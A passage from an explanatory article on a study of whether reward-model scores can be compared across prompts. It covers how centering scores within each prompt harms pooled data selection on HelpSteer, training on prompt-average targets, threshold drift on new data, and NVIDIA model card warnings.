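| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.333 | −0.025 | −0.096 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.264 | −0.052 | −0.087 |
| Tulu 3 | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.148 | −0.007 | −0.095 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.128 | +0.003 | −0.059 |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.150 | −0.024 | −0.101 |
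| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.107 |

Centering undid 14% to 75% of the gain over random selection on HelpSteer. The loss was clear for all six models on HelpSteer and IFEval, and for four of the six on RoSE. On HelpSteer, it persisted whether the researchers kept 10% or 70% of the responses.

The three models trained on pairs lost about as much as the others or more, although the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't reward correct levels. Their levels must therefore have become informative in some other way, such as through the shared features described earlier. The models trained on ratings selected slightly better responses, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because ArmoRM and DPA were trained on HelpSteer ratings.

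The size of each loss depends on what share of the kept responses centering replaced and how much worse the replacements were. For the first Skywork model, centering replaced half of them. The removed responses had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements averaged 2.65, so the average rating of the kept responses changed by 0.50 · (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33.

Two commercial LLM judges showed the same pattern on HelpSteer. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to grade each response ten times and averaged the grades. Selecting responses by these averages gave mean ratings of 3.23 for Sonnet and 3.26 for Haiku, and centering lowered these by 0.098 and 0.215. Peng and colleagues trained WildReward on user satisfaction so that its scores would be comparable across queries. The responses selected with it had a mean rating of 3.24, and centering lowered this by 0.165.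 WildReward did no better than reward models that weren't trained to make scores comparable across queries.

### What centering takes away

Suppose a developer keeps the two highest-scoring responses out of four, and the human ratings are 4 and 3 for the two responses to one prompt and 2 and 1 for the two responses to another. If the scores match the ratings, the developer keeps the responses rated 4 and 3, for an average of 3.5. Centering the scores within each prompt removes the real difference in quality between the two pairs. Both pairs then score 0.5 and −0.5, so the developer keeps the responses rated 4 and 2, for an average of 3.

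A prompt's average score combines the arbitrary constant with the average quality of its responses, so centering removes both. On HelpSteer, about 26% of the variance in human ratings was between prompts, so centering could remove real differences in quality. After centering, the third of prompts with the best-rated responses received 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 places, and the third with the worst-rated responses received 28 to 91 more.

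The result also depends on which model writes the reference responses. Using only the six references from one of the two small models, Qwen3-1.7B, increased the loss by a further 0.026 to 0.092 points. References from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, gave smaller losses. A centered score measures how much better a response is than what the reference model would have written. If that model does badly on hard prompts, an ordinary answer to a hard prompt will have a high centered score.

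The researchers also tested whether subtracting only part of the reference average would work better. They chose the fraction on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. The best fraction was zero for every reward model, except in one of the two trials with Tulu 3, where it was 10%. They also fitted a formula with separate weights for a prompt's reference average and for a response's distance from it. Its selections were not clearly better either, differing from those of the raw scores by between −0.011 and +0.018 points. For this dataset, raw scores already weighted the two parts about as well as the formula could.

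A predictor that used only the prompt, and so made the same prediction for all four responses to it, selected responses averaging 3.02 to 3.15, well above the 2.83 for random selection. For both Skywork models, it also did better than a predictor that used only centered scores.

In a similar calculation, the researchers let each reward model keep its within-prompt rankings, but had someone who knew the ratings choose how many responses to keep from each prompt. The gain was 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would add only another 0.035 to 0.055. These figures exaggerate what a better reward model could achieve, because each response had only one rating, so choosing by ratings also exploits the annotators' errors. But they show why a test of within-prompt ranking reveals so little about pooled selection.

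IFEval is an extreme case. All six responses passed the check on 218 prompts, and all six failed on 54. The 218 prompts supplied 1,308 passing responses, more than the 974 needed to keep 30% of the pool. A program could achieve a perfect result just by recognizing easy prompts, which is a reason for caution about the measure. A developer who wants correct responses may be satisfied with such a selection, but one who wants to teach a model something new may prefer responses to harder prompts, even at a lower pass rate.

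### Training a reward model on prompt averages

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether training can improve the levels. They split the rating loss into the two terms described earlier, one for errors within a prompt and one for the difference between the prompt's average score and its average rating. They trained small Qwen3 models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts in three ways. The first used both terms. The second replaced each prompt's average rating with that of another prompt, chosen at random. The third left out the term for averages.

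They trained five models of each kind at each of two sizes and tested them on 1,123 other prompts, again keeping 30% of the responses. Random selection averaged 2.85, and sorting by the ratings gave 3.81.

| Training target for prompt averages | 0.6B: rating of kept set | 0.6B: within-prompt accuracy | 1.7B: rating of kept set | 1.7B: within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% | 3.345 | 75.3% |
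| Permuted | 3.175 | 73.7% | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| None | 3.202 | 74.2% | 3.226 | 76.1% |

At both sizes, the models without a target for averages were the best at ranking responses to the same prompt, but they selected worse responses from the pool than the models with correct targets. Choosing a model by within-prompt accuracy would therefore have led to worse selections from the pool. With 1.7 billion parameters, the difference in the kept set was 0.118 points (interval 0.072 to 0.160), and it favored the models with correct targets in all five matched pairs. The models with correct targets achieved 52% of the possible gain over random selection, compared with 39% for those without a target.

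Permuted averages did about as badly as no averages. A network can't predict a randomly assigned target from the prompt, so its best prediction is the overall average. Training therefore pushes every prompt towards the same level, which is similar to centering.

For the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the advantage of correct targets remained after reference centering on a second set of prompts. The simplest explanation for the advantage, that correct targets improved the prompt levels, may therefore be incomplete. Centering may have left some of the difference in levels, or training with correct averages may also have changed the sizes of the gaps on different prompts.

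A second experiment used 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2 and included the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters, those trained on ratings selected responses from the HelpSteer pool that averaged 3.222, which was 0.180 points higher than the 3.042 for the Bradley–Terry models. When each model picked the best of four responses to a prompt, the difference was only 0.016, which could be chance. These results give a developer who needs only best-of-n little reason to prefer either kind of training. Training on ratings did better in pooled selection, but the ratings also contained information about how much the responses differed, which the Bradley–Terry loss ignored.

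### Where the levels mislead

The case for trusting raw levels is much weaker on HelpSteer2, where the six reward models' scores differed greatly in level between prompts but human ratings did not. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in each model's scores and about none of the variance in human ratings (the estimated share was −0.01; estimates can fall below zero because the method corrects for chance).

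This doesn't prove that the reward models were wrong. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 differ in where their responses came from, who rated them and how, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of these differences. If HelpSteer2 annotators judged each response partly by comparing it with the other response to the same prompt, their ratings would lose some of the real differences between prompts.

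The between-prompt share of variance is also hard to interpret. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, a large share of the variance still lay between the original prompts, because responses to one prompt resemble each other in topic and style. But on HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Most of the useful information about quality had disappeared, and a developer who knew only the between-prompt share couldn't have detected this loss.

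Comparing levels directly with human judgments gives mixed results. To avoid counting the same rating errors twice, the researchers averaged the reward scores for half of each prompt's responses and the human ratings for the other half. On HelpSteer, the correlation between these averages was 0.22 to 0.31, fairly close to the 0.38 between the two halves of the human ratings. On Reddit posts, with votes as ratings, it was only 0.00 to 0.09, compared with 0.54 between the two halves of the votes. Votes partly reflect how many people saw a post, which can't be determined from the text. Even so, levels that help on one dataset can be almost useless on another.

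Centering didn't fix selection on HelpSteer2 either. Each prompt in this dataset has two responses, and the researchers centered each score by subtracting the other response's score. The share of kept responses that raters had judged worse than the other response fell from 21–27% to 10–18%, but the average rating of the kept responses also fell, by 0.01 to 0.24 points. A single response is a poor baseline because a mediocre answer paired with a terrible one gets a high centered score.

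### Moving a threshold to new data

Fixed thresholds are more fragile than pooled selection because adding a constant to every score can change how many responses pass. The researchers chose a threshold for each reward model that kept 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, these thresholds kept between 26% and 35%. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six reward models and 32% to 33% for the sixth, the Llama-based Skywork model.

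A developer who had planned for a fixed amount of training data would have got up to twice that amount. A good absolute threshold should keep more responses when the responses are better, so keeping more isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers therefore also checked what share of the kept responses had ratings below 2. For four of the six reward models, this share stayed within five percentage points of its value on the original data.

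Five points is a generous margin. With the Qwen-based Skywork model, the share rose from 0.4% to 4.0% in one of the two trials, which still counts as stable. But 0.4% was only about one response, so we can't conclude that the true error rate rose tenfold. With DPA, the share rose from 0.4% to 8.0% in the same trial, which would be a problem for anyone using the threshold to keep out bad answers.

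If the goal is to keep a certain number of responses, ranking the new pool and taking the top ones is safer than reusing a threshold. Ranking doesn't guarantee quality, though, because the top 30% of a bad pool may still be bad.

### Does better selection produce a better model?

The practical reason to select highly rated responses is to train a better language model on them, but evidence for this use is missing. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected one set of preference data by raw scores and another by centered scores, then fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each. The sets had only 30% of their combined contents in common, but the resulting models won just 50% to 51% of comparisons against the original model, and LLM judges showed no preference between the two fine-tuned models.

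This is weak evidence that selection doesn't matter. Fine-tuning barely changed the models' win rate, so there was little room for one selection to beat the other. The judges were also unreliable. In the tests of one kind of fine-tuning, when the order of the two responses was swapped, one judge kept the same verdict on only 22% to 27% of prompts and the other on only 8% to 12%.

The study is also a recent preprint, its main centering test covers only 378 prompts, and the models in its training experiments are small. The two other collections differ from HelpSteer in subject, source of responses and measure of quality, so comparing them can't show which of these differences determines how much is lost by centering. The researchers had also lost the weights of some models from the experiment with preference pairs and trained replacements. The three kinds of target came out in the same order,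 but the replacements ranked 15% to 19% of the pairs differently from the originals.

### What model cards recommend

NVIDIA published *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward* with a model card, a page that describes the model's training and intended use. The card says that a higher score means higher quality for responses to the same prompt, but that "the same cannot be said" for responses to different prompts. This fairly describes what training on comparisons guarantees. The warning is more notable because NVIDIA trained this model on ratings as well as comparisons.

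The same card recommends using exact scores instead of rounded ones for "response filtering/ranking". Ranking the responses to each prompt is consistent with the earlier warning, but filtering a whole dataset with one threshold is not, because it treats a score of 2 on one prompt as equal to a score of 2 on another. A user who missed the warning could make this mistake by following the card's advice.

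The warning also appears on the card for NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward-HF*, a converted version that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured. Differences between prompts made up 57% of the variance in its scores on HelpSteer and 27% on HelpSteer2. For human ratings, the shares were 26% and about zero.

NVIDIA's later model cards differ in whether they explicitly warn against comparing rewards across prompts. A copy of the card for *Qwen-3-Nemotron-32B-Reward* (2025) warns that a higher reward "does not translate across unrelated prompts". The card for *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle* (2025) explains what a higher score means only "for the same prompt" and does not explicitly warn about different prompts.

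This last model does have a natural zero. A user supplies a principle, such as correctness, and asks whether a response satisfies it. The score is the log odds of "Yes" over "No", so zero means that the two words are equally likely. In the card's example, the answer "1+1=2" scores 4.875, a 99.2% probability of "Yes", and "1+1=3" scores −4.875. As with accept-or-reject labels, the standard for a "Yes" may differ between prompts.

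These warnings are compatible with the finding that raw scores helped on HelpSteer, because a score can be useful on average across prompts and still be wrong for many pairs of prompts.

### Testing a score before using it across prompts

The most useful test is to make the intended decision on a small scale and have people judge the result. For example, a developer who plans to filter customer-support answers can collect a pool of them, select from it exactly as planned, and compare the selected answers with a random selection, using human ratings or another measure of success. The developer can also try centered scores and keeping the best response to each prompt, because a method that depends less on score levels may do just as well.

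A general benchmark can't replace this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies attempts to remove a bias, such as a preference for long answers, from a reward model. It proves that a successful correction and a harmful one can look identical on a fixed evaluation dataset, even to someone who knows the true rewards there. The difference may appear only in the responses that a policy produces after training on the corrected scores. In one experiment, a length penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open questions. Filtering existing responses is a milder intervention than training a policy, but the highest-scoring responses can also differ from the rest of the pool, so the developer should examine those in particular.

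Comparing two scoring methods requires labels only for the responses that one keeps and the other discards. Suppose each method keeps 454 responses, of which 350 (77%) are the same. The shared responses contribute equally to both averages, so any difference comes from the 104 responses unique to each method. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and their errors are independent, labelling those 208 responses gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of 0.23 · √(2/104) = 0.032. That is precise enough to detect most of the losses that centering causes on HelpSteer.

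Responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent usually understates the uncertainty. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski account for this in their test by repeatedly drawing whole prompts at random from the pool and redoing the selection each time. The spread of the results reflects both the choice of prompts and the instability of the selection.

The developer should check a threshold separately on data from a different source or a later month, and record both how many responses pass and how good those responses are. A count alone would miss a fall in quality if the number passing stayed the same. If twice as many responses pass and their quality is the same, the threshold may be working as intended.

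Within-prompt accuracy belongs in a separate column of the results, although the model that scores best on it sometimes also scores best on the pooled test. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose among nine scorers on HelpSteer, they gained 0.040 points by using pooled selection instead of within-prompt accuracy, but the gain disappeared when they left out the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Reporting both numbers is mainly useful for finding the cause of a bad result. If a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt badly, more of the usual within-prompt comparisons can help. If it ranks them well but selects a bad set from the pool, the developer needs ratings or comparisons between prompts.
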